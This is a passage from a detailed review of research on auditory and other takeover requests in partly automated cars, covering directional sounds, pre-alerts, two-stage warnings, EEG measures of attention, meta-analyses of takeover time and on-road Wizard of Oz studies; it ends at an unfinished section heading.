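A sound from the left can mean "steer left" or "something dangerous is on the left", and the two call for opposite movements. Drivers who have not learned the meaning may ignore the direction. In the 2017 experiment with a stationary car and two free lanes, Petermeijer and colleagues played some of the beeps from the left or right without telling drivers. Drivers passed the car on the left in 115 of 126 takeovers with beeps, including 38 of the 42 in which the beeps came from the right. Most said afterwards that they had not noticed any difference in direction. Habit evidently influenced them more than the sound did, since German traffic rules prohibit overtaking on the right on motorways.

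Direction can still make a request easier to understand. *A user study of directional tactile and auditory user interfaces* (Gruden, Tomažič and colleagues, 2022) tested 36 people in a simulator, who interpreted directional requests correctly more often than non-directional ones. Sound with ambient light redirected their attention faster than vibration with ambient light, but drivers left the road less often with vibration.

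Researchers disagree about whether a directional sound should mark the danger or the side to steer toward. De Winter and colleagues describe an early experiment in which people turned a steering wheel in response to a tone, with no view of a road, and were faster when the tone marked the side to steer toward. When the same research group repeated the comparison in a simulator with visible traffic, drivers were faster when the sound marked the danger. One explanation is that drivers who can see the traffic use the sound to find the hazard and then decide how to avoid it, while those who can't must rely on the sound to know which way to steer.

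Time pressure may also affect which side is better for the sound. Straughn, Gray and Tan studied manual driving in fog and found that sounds worked better on the danger side when drivers had 4 s to respond, but on the escape side when they had 2 s. Chen and colleagues later found that the danger side was better across the whole range from 2 to 4 s, but their participants watched videos. In Delft, the two types of warning led to equally fast and accurate responses. In Leeds, responses were 0.04 s faster when the warning named the free lane, and accuracy did not differ significantly.

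These differences matter less than a misunderstanding, which could send the driver into the occupied lane. "Danger left" is unclear even as a sentence when a stationary car is also straight ahead, as de Winter and colleagues acknowledge. "Go left" avoids that confusion, and participants in Delft found it more satisfying, but it encourages drivers to move over without checking. Drivers have already learned from rumble strips, which make a noise on the side where the car is leaving its lane, that a sound from one side can mean danger there. The Leeds drivers used only one meaning per drive and had just practised it, so their error rates don't show how often people would confuse the two meanings in an unfamiliar car.

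### An alert 20 seconds ahead

An early alert, or pre-alert, gives drivers time to prepare before they must act. Van der Heiden, Iqbal and Janssen (2017), in *Priming Drivers before Handover in Semi-Autonomous Cars*, tested two kinds on 24 drivers. In half of the drives, participants also used a phone to transcribe a video lecture or enter events in a calendar. A voice always said "Automation disabled" 1 s before the car handed over control. In some drives this was the only warning. In others, beeps began about 20 s before the voice, either in bursts of three at 20, 10 and 1 s before it, or as a continuous series that kept getting faster.

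Drivers used the extra time both to carry on with the phone and to look at the road. During the 20 s before the handover, drivers with a phone task looked at the road 23% of the time (about 5 s) without a pre-alert, 49% (about 10 s) with the bursts and 54% (about 11 s) with the accelerating beeps. Many looked up after each burst, especially the first. With the accelerating beeps, drivers shifted their gaze to the road more gradually.

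Drivers who heard the accelerating beeps stopped typing in about half the time that drivers without a pre-alert took. Combined with the published averages for the two phone tasks, this means that they kept typing for roughly 7 to 9 s after the first beep. Some said they liked being able to finish their task before the handover. The phone recorded the last key press but not whether the task was complete, so the experiment cannot show how many finished.

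At the handover itself, pre-alerts mainly reduced the number of very late responses. Van der Heiden and colleagues measured response time from when the automation switched off to the first braking or steering input. In every condition most drivers responded within 0.2 s, which is possible only because they had begun to prepare beforehand. Responses took longer than 0.6 s in 9 of 48 handovers without a pre-alert, 5 with the bursts and 2 with the accelerating beeps. Drivers with a phone task also slowed down sooner after a pre-alert.

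The pre-alerts did not clearly make driving safer. The researchers judged 13 of 96 handovers unsafe without a pre-alert, 13 with the bursts and 8 with the accelerating beeps. Most of the unsafe handovers involved a dog crossing the road, and looking at the road earlier may not have helped much with such a small, sudden hazard. Half the drivers preferred the accelerating beeps, and the other half preferred the bursts because they found them less disruptive.

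Pre-alerts also changed what drivers did before any alert sounded. Drivers with a phone task looked at the road 9% of the time in drives without pre-alerts, but only 4 to 5% of the time in drives with them, apparently because they relied on the sound to know when to look up. This is reasonable if the car always gives 20 s of notice. But a car that detects a stranded vehicle only with its own sensors cannot give that much notice, and a driver used to pre-alerts may have been watching the road even less than one who never receives them.

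### Two messages, two clocks

A two-stage warning first asks the driver to pay attention and later to take over, a more explicit version of the staged display in Forster and colleagues' experiment. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems*, looked for the best gap between the two messages. Thirty-two young drivers played Tetris on a phone while a simulated car drove at 100 km/h. A voice said "Attention please", then said "Take over please" 3, 5, 7 or 9 s later, when the car was 7 s from an obstacle.

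The researchers timed drivers' hand responses from the first message and their takeovers from the second. The other two columns show the same hand responses timed from the second message and the same takeovers timed from the first.

| Gap between messages | Hand on the wheel, from the first message | Hand on the wheel, relative to the second message | Takeover, from the second message | Takeover, from the first message |
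|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 3.30 s | 0.30 s after | 1.52 s | 4.52 s |
| 5 s | 3.64 s | 1.36 s before | 1.15 s | 6.15 s |
| 7 s | 4.37 s | 2.63 s before | 1.25 s | 8.25 s |
| 9 s | 5.39 s | 3.61 s before | 1.52 s | 10.52 s |

Drivers took longest to put their hands on the wheel after the first message when the second came 9 s later, but on average they were holding it more than 3 s before they had to act. They were fastest when the gap was 3 s, yet on average they reached the wheel only after the second message. The published takeover times of 1.2 to 1.5 s were measured from the second message. Measured from the first, they were between 4.5 and 10.5 s, because the instructions required drivers to wait. The shorter times therefore do not show that people react faster to two-stage warnings than to a single warning.

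Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers reached for the wheel sooner with a short gap because the situation seemed more critical. The second message may also explain part of the pattern. With a 3 s gap, it prompted drivers who had not yet taken the wheel, while with a 9 s gap those drivers could keep playing or watching for another 6 s.

The researchers recommend a gap of 5 s. With this gap, drivers took over quickly after the second message and rated their awareness of the situation higher than with a 3 s gap. They may have needed more than 3 s to take in the scene, and after 9 s their attention may have drifted again. However, all drivers avoided the obstacles, and the gap did not affect how abruptly they braked or swerved. The road was otherwise empty, so drivers might need a longer gap in denser traffic.

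The researchers did not track the drivers' eyes, so this experiment does not show how drivers divided the extra time between Tetris and the road. It also had no condition with a single warning. Zhang and colleagues cite two earlier studies that compared one-stage and two-stage warnings, and both found that two stages worked better. In one, drivers who first received a request to monitor the road took over faster after the takeover request and stayed further from a collision.

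Earlier warnings also require the car to predict further ahead. De Winter and colleagues point out that sensor noise and unpredictable traffic can then cause false alarms. A false alarm is less disruptive if the first message only asks for attention, because the driver looks up and the car keeps driving. But drivers who have looked up for nothing several times may respond less readily to the next warning.

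## Brain recordings and other tests of whether drivers take in the sound

A driver who keeps reading after an alert may not have noticed it, or may have noticed it and decided it could wait. In both cases, the driver can take the same time to look at the road and put their hands on the wheel. To tell the two cases apart, some researchers record the brain's electrical activity, which changes within half a second of an unexpected sound even if the person does nothing.

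### How a recording can show that a sound registered

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures small voltages on the scalp through electrodes in a cap. The response to a single sound is only a few millionths of a volt (microvolts, µV), and larger voltages from other brain activity and from eye movements hide it. Researchers therefore play many sounds, line up the recordings at the moment each sound starts and average them. Activity unrelated to the sound tends to cancel out, while the response to the sound remains. Researchers call the result an event-related potential. The unrelated activity, or noise, shrinks with the square root of the number of sounds:

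remaining noise = noise in a single recording ÷ √(number of sounds)

If the noise in one recording is 20 µV (an invented value), averaging the recordings from 50 sounds reduces it to about 2.8 µV, low enough to reveal a response of 8 µV. Averaging only four recordings leaves 10 µV of noise, which is larger than the response. Drivers in takeover experiments usually receive too few requests for a clear average, so most of these studies use dozens of sounds unrelated to driving.

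In the usual procedure, the oddball task, people mostly hear one tone, but occasionally hear a second tone or a novel sound, such as a dog barking or a person laughing. To isolate the brain's response to something unexpected, researchers subtract the average response to the common tone from the average response to the novel sounds. This difference peaks near the front of the head about 0.35 s after the sound starts, and researchers call the peak the frontal P3 or P3a.

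According to *Detecting unacceptable behavior of an autonomous vehicle using electroencephalography*, researchers usually associate the P3a with orienting attention to unexpected or significant events. They associate a similar peak further back on the head, the P3b, with updating working memory. People produce a frontal P3 without having to press a button or respond in any other way, which is useful because having to respond would make them listen more closely.

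*From Driver to Supervisor* (2023) describes three stages in which the brain registers a sound after 0.10 to 0.15 s, categorises it after 0.25 to 0.40 s, and turns back to the main task after 0.5 to 0.6 s. The frontal P3 belongs to the second stage, when the sound has already drawn some attention and the listener is evaluating it, so it can't be assigned clearly to either attention allocation or information processing. All three stages are over before most drivers in takeover experiments look up. In Forster and colleagues' experiment, speech shortened the time between the first glance and the first touch of the wheel, which is several seconds too late for the frontal P3 to capture.

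### Whether automation makes drivers more open to sounds

Earlier studies had found a smaller frontal P3 brain response in people who were driving than in people viewing a stationary scene. If steering causes the reduction, the response should recover when the car drives itself. *Susceptibility to audio signals during autonomous driving* (van der Heiden, Janssen and colleagues, 2018) tested this by recording the brain activity of 18 students at a desktop simulator. In separate five-minute blocks, the students looked at a still picture of the road, drove, or watched a recorded drive that the researchers presented as a self-driving car. Each block contained 130 sounds, 13 of them novel. Half the students had to press a button whenever they heard the rarer tone, and the others could ignore every sound.

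| Average result | Frontal P3 to novel sounds (18 people) | Button press after the rarer tone (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary picture | 10.3 µV | 0.545 s |
| Automated driving | 7.8 µV | 0.551 s |
| Manual driving | 6.2 µV | 0.594 s |

Automated driving reduced the frontal P3 about two-fifths less than manual driving did. All three differences between conditions were significant, although the one between automated and manual driving only just was.

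A smaller brain response is not the same as a slower reaction. The frontal P3 was about a quarter smaller during automated driving than with the stationary picture, but students pressed the button only 0.006 s later on average. The comparison is imperfect because they pressed the button for a tone they were listening for, while the frontal P3 came from sounds they could ignore. With nine people, the experiment could also easily have missed a real difference in reaction time. The students were already facing the screen, so neither measure shows how long a distracted driver would take to look up.

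Having to respond affected the frontal P3 more than automation did. The P3 to novel sounds averaged 9.6 µV in students who had to press the button for the other tone, compared with 6.6 µV in those who did not. Van der Heiden and colleagues compare the first group to drivers of Level 3 cars, who must respond to a takeover request, and the second to drivers of Level 4 cars, for whom responding is optional. However, the first group had to respond about 13 times in five minutes. A driver on a motorway might wait hours for a takeover request, and may not stay as ready for one.

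*From Driver to Supervisor* found that automation had the opposite effect in a real car. Thirty drivers with no experience of automated cars each sat in an adapted Volkswagen Golf on a test track near Stuttgart, with a safety driver beside them. They drove manually, supervised the car at Level 2 and let it drive at Level 3, while wearing headphones that played sounds they had been told they could ignore. The frontal P3 averaged 1.44 µV in manual driving and was significantly lower at Level 2 (1.05 µV) and Level 3 (0.92 µV). These values are not comparable with the simulator ones because the two teams processed their recordings differently.

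The drivers rated Level 3 as the least demanding condition. If the brain response depended only on how much mental capacity the main task left free, it should have been strongest at Level 3. *From Driver to Supervisor* suggests instead that people listen more closely to their surroundings when steering a real car, because outside sounds might matter to them. The novelty of being driven may also have distracted these drivers, and boredom may have made people in the earlier simulator studies pay more attention to the sounds. The experiment could not separate these explanations. It also did not include a takeover request at Level 3, so it is unclear whether drivers would have responded less to a sound meant for them.

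### Spoken commands and recognisable sounds

A few researchers have recorded responses to sounds designed for vehicles. *Use the Right Sound for the Right Job* (Glatz, Krupenia and colleagues, 2018) compared spoken commands with auditory icons, recognisable sounds that stand for something, such as a shutter click for taking a photo. The sounds were notifications for long-distance truck drivers, particularly during automated driving. One experiment tested students and the other professional truck drivers.

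The brain responses suggested that listeners more readily recognised the spoken commands as relevant targets, but were more likely to update their working memory of the context after hearing the icons. This is evidence that speech and other sounds can engage different processes, but not that speech helps only with understanding, because speech had its advantage in recognising relevance, which comes early in the response. The study also compared speech with icons that had their own meaning, so it cannot explain what Forster and colleagues' drivers gained when speech accompanied a plain beep.

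Glatz and colleagues recommend spoken commands for urgent requests and auditory icons for information about the situation. The recommendation is based on the brain responses alone, since participants performed equally well with both kinds of sound. For urgent requests, it also conflicts with more direct evidence about emergencies, the braking times in the card-game experiment by Politis and colleagues. Participants in that experiment braked sooner after abstract signals than after language-based ones.

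Results from a quiet laboratory may also be too favourable. *Using EEG to Understand why Behavior to Auditory In-vehicle Notifications Differs* (Chuang, Glatz and Krupenia, 2017), a related study of truck notifications, found that professional drivers in a realistic simulator identified the sounds more slowly and with less sensitivity than students in a laboratory. The groups differed in both experience and setting, so either could explain the gap.

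### Drivers who are talking or listening

Neither of the experiments on automation gave people another task while the car drove. In *The effect of cognitive load on auditory susceptibility during automated driving* (2022), 24 people in a simulated automated car heard a series of nouns. They either repeated each noun or named an action that goes with it, such as "hit" for "hammer". The researchers measured their brain response to another sound played after each noun. The frontal P3 was smaller when people had this task than when they had none, which the researchers attributed to mental load. But thinking of a verb, which is harder than repeating a word, did not reduce the response any further.

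In *Does level of cognitive load affect susceptibility?*, Janssen, Schutte and Kenemans (2024) tested this by adding a condition in which people only listened to the nouns. One group of 16 listened or repeated the noun, and another group of 16 listened or named a verb. The frontal P3 fell when people had to repeat the noun or name a verb, but not when they only listened. Janssen and colleagues conclude that mental load does not itself reduce the response, which revises the explanation given in 2022. The concern about drivers who are talking remains. However, the test sounds came within 0.2 s of the end of each noun, when people were about to speak, so the effect may be brief.

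Steering can also weaken the response, as speaking does. *Steering demands diminish the early P3, late P3 and RON components* (Scheer, Bülthoff and Chuang, 2016) found that more people showed reduced responses to irrelevant sounds when steering was hard than when it was easy. Perhaps preparing any action, with the voice or the hands, makes people less responsive to sounds. That would not explain why van der Heiden and colleagues' students responded less when they watched an automated drive than when they looked at a still picture, because neither required them to act.

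*P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?* reports that the size of people's brain response correlated with how often they failed to notice tones while busy with another task. These people had to respond to the tones, and the researchers assume that they measured the P3b. The finding therefore doesn't show that a driver with a small frontal P3 will miss a takeover request.

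A driver who hears the alert may still overlook the hazard. In *The Elephant in the Road*, people drove a simulator while listening to traffic updates on the radio. When the listening task was demanding, they were much less likely to notice an unexpected animal and noticed fewer billboards and other vehicles. Janssen and colleagues' participants only had to hear single words, which may be why listening had no comparable effect on them. The radio listeners were driving manually, but a driver who has just taken over has to search the same kind of scene.

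Talking seems to do less harm in takeover experiments than in brain recordings. In a series of studies on non-driving tasks, Wandtner found that a task involving listening and speaking impaired takeovers only slightly. Tasks that occupied the eyes and hands were worse, particularly when drivers had to put an object down. In Petermeijer and colleagues' experiment with 101 people, a phone call did not significantly slow drivers either. Talking may weaken the first brain response to a sound without delaying the takeover much, because a driver in conversation can keep watching the road with both hands free. But Wandtner found that a task's mental demand also matters, so a difficult conversation may be worse than small talk.

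One way to avoid the competition is to match the type of alert to what the driver is doing. Pakdamanian, Kraus and colleagues (2022), in *Enjoy the Ride Consciously with CAWA*, tested this with warnings to pay attention, given about 40 s before a takeover tone. Drivers saw the warning on a head-up display during a conversation, received a text message while playing a phone game, felt the seat vibrate during a film and heard speech while reading. In another session, they heard the spoken warning during all four tasks. The 19 people in the analysis took over more safely and were more aware of the situation when the warning matched the task. This result combines all four tasks, so it does not show how much a silent warning helped during conversation.

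A distraction can also begin after the takeover request, for example when a phone rings. For *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* (2026), Berger, Damm and colleagues simulated this in a laboratory with 45 people who watched videos of a moving car. Some cues indicated whether they would have to change lane or speed, and others did not. In half the trials, participants first had to decide whether a string of letters was a real word. The informative cue made their driving response 0.050 s faster without the word task and 0.037 s faster with it.

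These savings are tiny because participants made simple, well-practised button presses. The informative cue's advantage shrank with practice but never disappeared. Forster and colleagues' experiment could not show whether speech would still help once drivers had learned the display, but this result makes a small lasting benefit more plausible.

### Drivers with hearing loss

Some drivers cannot rely on sound at all. *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* cites a study of 65,533 drivers of heavy vehicles in which 26.8% had some hearing loss. Its own experiment tested 40 people who reported no hearing loss, half of whom wore earplugs under noise-cancelling headphones that played white noise. The takeover requests were all silent and used a symbol, a vibrating seat or both.

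| Average time from the takeover request | Symbol | Vibration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First steering or braking input | 1.61 s | 1.65 s | 1.38 s |
| 2-degree turn of the steering wheel | 2.50 s | 2.55 s | 2.13 s |

Drivers responded fastest to the combination, so alerting them through two senses can help even when neither is hearing. Blocking people's hearing made no significant difference, but the researchers caution that this does not prove the two groups performed equally well. No request included sound, so the study also could not show how much a beep would disadvantage a driver with hearing loss. Earplugs also cannot reproduce the habits people develop over years of hearing loss, such as looking around more.

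The experiment also varied what the signals meant. Drivers made their first input after 1.45 s when the signal was a plain alert, 1.58 s when it showed where another vehicle was approaching and 1.61 s when it told them which way to go, so the extra content slightly delayed their first response. With the symbol and vibration together, however, drivers who received information about the other vehicle manoeuvred more gently than those who received a plain alert, with a peak acceleration of 7.6 m/s² compared with 9.1 m/s².

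## Reviews that pool many studies

Most of the experiments on sound had fewer than 50 participants, and each used its own alerts, hazards and non-driving tasks. A meta-analysis combines many such experiments to estimate an effect more precisely and check whether it holds under different conditions. The largest meta-analysis on takeover time, by Zhang and colleagues (2019), covers 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators.

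The 129 studies supplied 520 mean takeover times, one for each experimental condition. These ranged from 0.69 s to 19.79 s and averaged 2.72 s. Zhang and colleagues classed a request as auditory whenever it included a sound, and did not separate beeps from speech. Their results can therefore show the effect of adding sound to a takeover request, but not the effect of adding speech to a tone, which Forster and colleagues tested.

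### Three ways of comparing takeover times

Zhang and colleagues analysed the takeover times in three ways, which seem to disagree about sound.

The first method compares pairs of conditions from the same study that differ in one respect. It subtracts one condition's mean takeover time from the other's and averages the differences across studies. Since the simulator and the hazard stay the same within each pair, the result is good evidence of cause and effect. By this method, drivers took back control 1.41 s sooner on average with an auditory request than with a visual-only one.

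That figure comes from only four or five studies, too few for the statistical test to show a significant difference even if every study favoured sound. If sound made no difference, the chance of five studies all pointing the same way would still be 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 6%, which is above the usual 5% limit. The average also counts every study equally, whatever its size, so one study can shift it a long way. In the flashing-symbol experiment by Naujoks and colleagues, a few very slow responses produced a gap of 3.9 s between the means. If one of five studies had a gap that large, the other four would average only about 0.8 s.

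The second method compares all 520 means across studies. Takeovers were slower with sound, averaging 2.80 s (436 means) compared with 2.33 s without it (84 means). Zhang and colleagues write in their summary that all three methods link auditory requests to shorter takeover times, but these raw averages show the opposite.

The two groups of conditions differed in much more than sound. The published correlations imply that about 93% of the conditions with sound were at Level 3 or above, compared with about 63% of those without. Level 2 drivers have to watch the road, and their takeover times averaged 2.14 s, compared with 2.80 s at the higher levels. The difference in automation level alone would make takeovers with sound look about 0.2 s slower.

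The 84 conditions without sound were also mixed. In 34 of them, drivers received no request and had to notice the problem themselves, and about 31 of those 34 were at Level 2. Judging from the correlations, about 35 of the remaining 50 used vibration, which did as well as sound in the within-study comparison. So only about 15 of the 520 means came from a purely visual request, which is the most important comparison for judging sound.

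The third method, a linear mixed-effects model, estimates the influence of several factors at once and allows for some studies being slower than others overall. It predicts the natural logarithm of the takeover time by adding a coefficient for each factor that applies. Zhang and colleagues' baseline is an urgent Level 3 takeover, with 8 s or less before a collision. The driver has a visual task but no handheld device, does not have to allow for other traffic, and hears the request:

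1.0620 + 0.2850 (Level 3) + 0.0975 (visual task) − 0.4658 (high urgency) − 0.2129 (sound) = 0.7658

Converting back from the logarithm gives a predicted takeover time of e^0.7658, or 2.15 s, with the sound. Without it, the last coefficient drops out, so the sum rises to 0.9787 and the predicted time to 2.66 s. Sound therefore shortens the predicted takeover time by 0.51 s, or about 19%. The published test statistic implies a 95% range of roughly 0.3 to 0.7 s for this reduction.

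Because the model uses logarithms, sound reduces the predicted reaction time by the same percentage in all conditions. When urgency is low, the model predicts 3.43 s with sound and about 4.24 s without, a saving of 0.8 s. This saving is larger than in urgent takeovers because the same percentage applies to a longer reaction time, so it is not a separate finding about low-urgency takeovers.

This is the best of the three estimates, but it doesn't isolate the difference between a beep and an icon. Visual signals had no significant effect in the model, so it treats a driver who sees a silent icon the same as one who receives no request. The model can adjust only for what researchers recorded, and many did not report how loud the alert was or how drowsy drivers were. Unexplained differences between studies were larger than those between conditions within a study.

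### Sound compared with other influences

The within-study results and the mixed model both allow a comparison between sound and other things that change takeover time.

| Change | Average within studies | Mixed model, around the 2.15 s baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.41 s faster than a visual-only request | 0.51 s faster than without sound |
| Vibration | 1.41 s faster than a visual-only request | 0.35 s faster when added to sound |
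| Any request instead of none | 0.58 s faster | Not included |
| More time or less urgency | 1.35 s slower with a longer time budget | 1.28 s slower with low instead of high urgency |
| Handheld device | 1.33 s slower | 0.56 s slower |
| Second takeover instead of first | 1.00 s faster | Not included |
| Visual task without a handheld device | 0.29 s slower | 0.20 s slower |
| Other traffic | 0.49 s slower | 0.43 s slower |

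In the mixed model, sound shortens reaction time by about as much as a handheld device lengthens it. This reduction is less than half of the difference between low and high urgency. The effect of urgency probably reflects drivers' motivation as well as their ability. A handheld device also adds a physical delay because drivers have to move their arms from the device to the wheel.

The effect of practice is about twice the model's estimate for sound. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in several conditions, which means many of the averages include takeovers by drivers who had already practised. A driver's first takeover in a new car is likely to be slower than those averages. Researchers who compare alerts must balance the order in which drivers hear them, or they may mistake the effect of practice for an effect of sound.

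The mixed model's estimate of how much vibration shortens reaction time is less certain than it looks, because the model has no term for the interaction between sound and vibration. It therefore applies the same percentage reduction whether or not the driver also hears an alert. An experiment by Yoon and colleagues (2019), which Liang and colleagues include in their review, tested the combinations directly in urgent takeovers.

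| Mean takeover time in Yoon and colleagues' experiment | During a phone conversation | While watching a video |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 2.56 s | 2.42 s |
| Sound | 2.32 s | 2.23 s |
| Visual and sound | 2.11 s | 1.97 s |
| Visual, sound and vibration | 2.22 s | 1.95 s |

Drivers reacted only about 0.2 s faster to sound alone than to the visual alert alone, a difference far smaller than 1.41 s. Adding sound to the visual alert shortened reaction times by 0.45 s both for people watching a video and for those talking on the phone, close to the mixed model's estimate. When vibration was also added, reaction times barely changed for people watching a video, and the average during phone conversations was slightly longer.

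Zhang and colleagues found almost no effect of directional requests on mean takeover time, but they note that such requests could still improve the manoeuvre, for example by making drivers more aware of the situation. Their search ended in December 2018, before the experiments by Ma and colleagues and by Arabian and colleagues, in which directional sounds made drivers 0.2 to 0.4 s faster. Those experiments placed hazards to one side or required drivers to choose a side, so a directional sound could help more.

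Zhang and colleagues conclude that car makers may shorten average takeover time only slightly by using new kinds of takeover request. They recommend preparing and training drivers, and building sensors that detect problems earlier. They also advise against allowing handheld tasks where an urgent takeover is possible.

### Newer pooled estimates

A more recent analysis appears to show a much larger benefit from alerts. According to NRSO, the road safety observatory of the National Technical University of Athens, Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis reviewed 51 studies of takeovers from Levels 2 and 3. They used meta-regression, which estimates how results vary with study characteristics. Their 2025 paper links takeover alerts to a 64.7% reduction in takeover time.

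The 64.7% figure comes from an equation in Sekadakis's doctoral dissertation, *Safety Assessment and Behaviour Modelling of Take-Over Dynamics in Automated Driving*. The equation has a term called "Driver Alert" with a coefficient of −4.081 s, so the model predicts a takeover time about 4.1 s shorter when this factor is present. That reduction is 64.7% of a reference time of about 6.3 s, and the percentages for the other factors are also shares of roughly 6.3 s.

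It probably compares takeovers with an alert to takeovers without one. The equation has no separate term for sound, and an alert could equally be a light or a vibration, so it does not compare sound with silence. This reading is somewhat uncertain because the dissertation's text lists "driver alertness" among the influences on takeover time, which would describe the driver, not the car.

The effect also seems too large to be the benefit of an alert. Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same studies and found that drivers took over 0.58 s faster with a request than without one, about a seventh of the Athens figure. Other terms in the Athens equation suggest that the equation partly reflects differences between studies. For instance, it predicts that urgent takeovers are 2.3 s slower, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that they were faster. It also adds 0.9 s when a study had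 unequal numbers of men and women, which is unlikely in itself to slow drivers down.

The newest pooled analysis of alert types, *Automated vehicle's human-machine interfaces design with haptic feedback* (2026), focuses on vibration. It combines 19 studies and finds that drivers generally respond faster to vibration than to visual alerts, particularly when they are doing a visually demanding task. They can respond faster still to combined alerts. Drivers often responded faster to vibration in the hands than in the seat, though this depended on the situation. The main findings do not include an advantage of vibration over sound, which is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that, within studies, the two reduced reaction time by the same amount.

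### Which part of the response became shorter

The main limit of these estimates is that they measure the whole response, so they cannot show which part of it a sound shortened. In an experiment by Petermeijer and colleagues with 101 people, drivers looked at the road 0.37 s sooner with beeps than with lights, so an earlier glance could account for much of the pooled reduction in response time. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different drivers and situations.

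Praetorius pooled first-glance times in a 2020 master's thesis. He selected the studies that suited his purpose from Zhang and colleagues' review and added three others, for a total of 265 groups of drivers from 67 studies. All but one study reported a takeover time, but only 15 reported how long drivers took to first look at the road, which averaged 1.23 s. Only five reported how long drivers took to first look away from the non-driving task, which averaged 0.50 s.

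Praetorius then used the pooled averages and standard deviations to simulate takeovers with different alerts. In the simulations, drivers looked away from their task and at the road soonest when a request combined sound with a visual signal. By the time they took over, the results for visual, auditory and combined requests almost overlapped. The type of alert therefore mattered most at the start, which is nearly the reverse of the claim that auditory alerts speed up only information processing.

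The evidence for this pattern is thin. Only eight groups in the database received a purely visual request, and not all of them had first-glance times. Praetorius did not adjust for other differences between studies, so the problem that made sound look slower in the raw averages could also affect these comparisons. As in Petermeijer and colleagues' experiment, the later times also vary more, which can hide a small difference.

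Pooled results can mislead when they draw on few experiments. In one case, drivers seemed to put their task aside for the last time after 0.94 s with combined requests but after 10.58 s with sound alone. All the data for sound alone came from one experiment with a pre-alert 21 s ahead, so drivers had good reason to carry on with their task.

The pooled studies also define takeover time differently. In 82 of the 260 groups with a takeover time, the measurement ended when the driver touched the wheel, while in most others the driver had to steer, brake or press something. A pooled takeover time therefore mixes the time drivers took to get physically ready to drive with the time they took to start controlling the car.

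*PREDICTOR* (Janssen, Praetorius and Borst, 2024) turned this work into an open-source tool that other researchers can add their own data to. More first-glance times from experiments with silent requests would be especially useful.

Like Arabian's thesis, *Effects of directional takeover request interfaces on drivers' gaze behaviour* reports that directional takeover requests guided drivers' attention towards hazards, but their effects on how drivers looked at the road and the mirrors varied. When the directional information was visual, drivers looked at the display more often and for longer. Both works compare directional requests with other requests, so neither shows whether a sound makes drivers look up sooner than silence does.

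### Fast takeovers and late drivers

A short takeover time can be a sign of danger, as in the experiments where drivers with less time took over faster but drove worse. NRSO reports that, across the 51 studies, shorter takeover times likewise went with harder braking and swerving, less steady lane keeping and moderately more crashes. An urgent hazard can cause both a fast reaction and a crash, so this pattern does not mean that reacting quickly causes crashes.

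A better interface can even lengthen the takeover. Sekadakis compared a basic interface with one that combined visual, auditory and vibrating cues and adapted its feedback to the driver. With the second interface, drivers recognised the request sooner but took longer to take over, and they had fewer near-collisions. The interfaces differed in too many ways to attribute the results to sound, but they show that measuring only takeover time can miss an improvement at the start of the response.

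Liang and colleagues approach the problem from the car's side and ask how much time it should give the driver. They reviewed 100 articles and propose setting the time budget in two parts:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer gives drivers extra time to stabilise the car and complete the manoeuvre, and allows for errors in the prediction. Liang and colleagues subtracted average takeover times from the time budgets suggested in earlier studies. The buffer averaged 6.00 s, while takeover time averaged 2.65 s. Saving half a second with a sound alert is a small gain compared with this buffer.

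The 6 s figure partly reflects which budgets researchers chose to test. In 8 of the 11 studies that Liang and colleagues list, the suggested budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. For example, one study tested 4 and 7 s and suggested 7 s, and another tested 3, 7, 11 and 15 s and suggested 15 s. Such studies show that the shorter budgets were worse, but they don't show when extra time stops helping.

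Liang and colleagues expect the benefit to follow an inverted U, with takeovers improving as the time budget grows beyond what the driver needs, leveling off, and then getting slightly worse when the budget is unnecessarily long. They expect the decline to come mainly from inefficiency and a poorer driver experience, while safety stays high. Drivers may also dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. The curve is a qualitative proposal, and they recommend experiments to measure its shape.

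Whatever the time budget, a car has to allow for its slowest drivers, and an average reaction time may not show how slow they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 drivers respond to one alert after 2 to 3 s, with an average of 2.5 s. With another alert, 95 drivers respond after 2.1 s and five after 10 s, which also averages about 2.5 s. If the time budget is 7 s, five drivers are late with the second alert and none with the first.

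Average takeover times give some information about late responses. Across 397 conditions, Zhang and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.82) between the mean takeover time and its standard deviation, so conditions with slower averages usually had more widely spread responses. But a crash may depend on an event far too rare to appear in an experiment, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. The average also leaves out drivers who never respond, since they have no takeover time, and this can make an alert look better than it is.

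In Praetorius's simulation, 7.86% of drivers had not taken over after 5 s, and 1.37% had not after 8 s. These are rough estimates of how many drivers might be late, not observed failures. Praetorius had only means and standard deviations, so he assumed a typical distribution of reaction times. Some drivers in the underlying studies also had long time budgets and no need to hurry. To find out whether sound prevents the latest responses, researchers would need individual takeover times, which Zhang and colleagues urge them to publish.

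## Studies on test tracks and public roads

Nearly all the experiments in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis took place in simulators, where drivers know that a crash cannot hurt them. Pipkorn (2022), in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, gives further reasons why the results may not carry over to real roads. Drivers use fine visual detail to judge whether an obstacle is moving, and they steer and brake partly by how the car's movement feels. A simulator may reproduce these cues poorly or leave them out. Researchers also choose simulators to study emergencies that they could not ethically stage elsewhere, and this focus on emergencies may make automation look more dangerous than it is in ordinary use.

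### A hidden driver instead of automation

Researchers use the Wizard of Oz method to study automated driving in real cars without building the automation. A hidden person drives while the participant believes that the car is driving itself. In Scharfe and Russwinkel's study near Stuttgart, the co-driver secretly drove from the passenger seat. Pipkorn and colleagues ran experiments in and around Gothenburg with Volvo XC90s, which a "wizard" drove from the middle back seat using a second steering wheel.

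On public roads, participants could see the head and shoulders of the wizard, the person secretly driving the car, but not the controls. The researchers told them that this person supervised the automation and would intervene only if necessary. This explanation made the deception believable, but it may also have made participants feel safer and look away from the road for longer than they would have alone. Researchers also cannot put a crashed car in a participant's lane in traffic, so experiments on public roads show how drivers respond to a request when nothing dangerous follows.

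### Where drivers look after the tone

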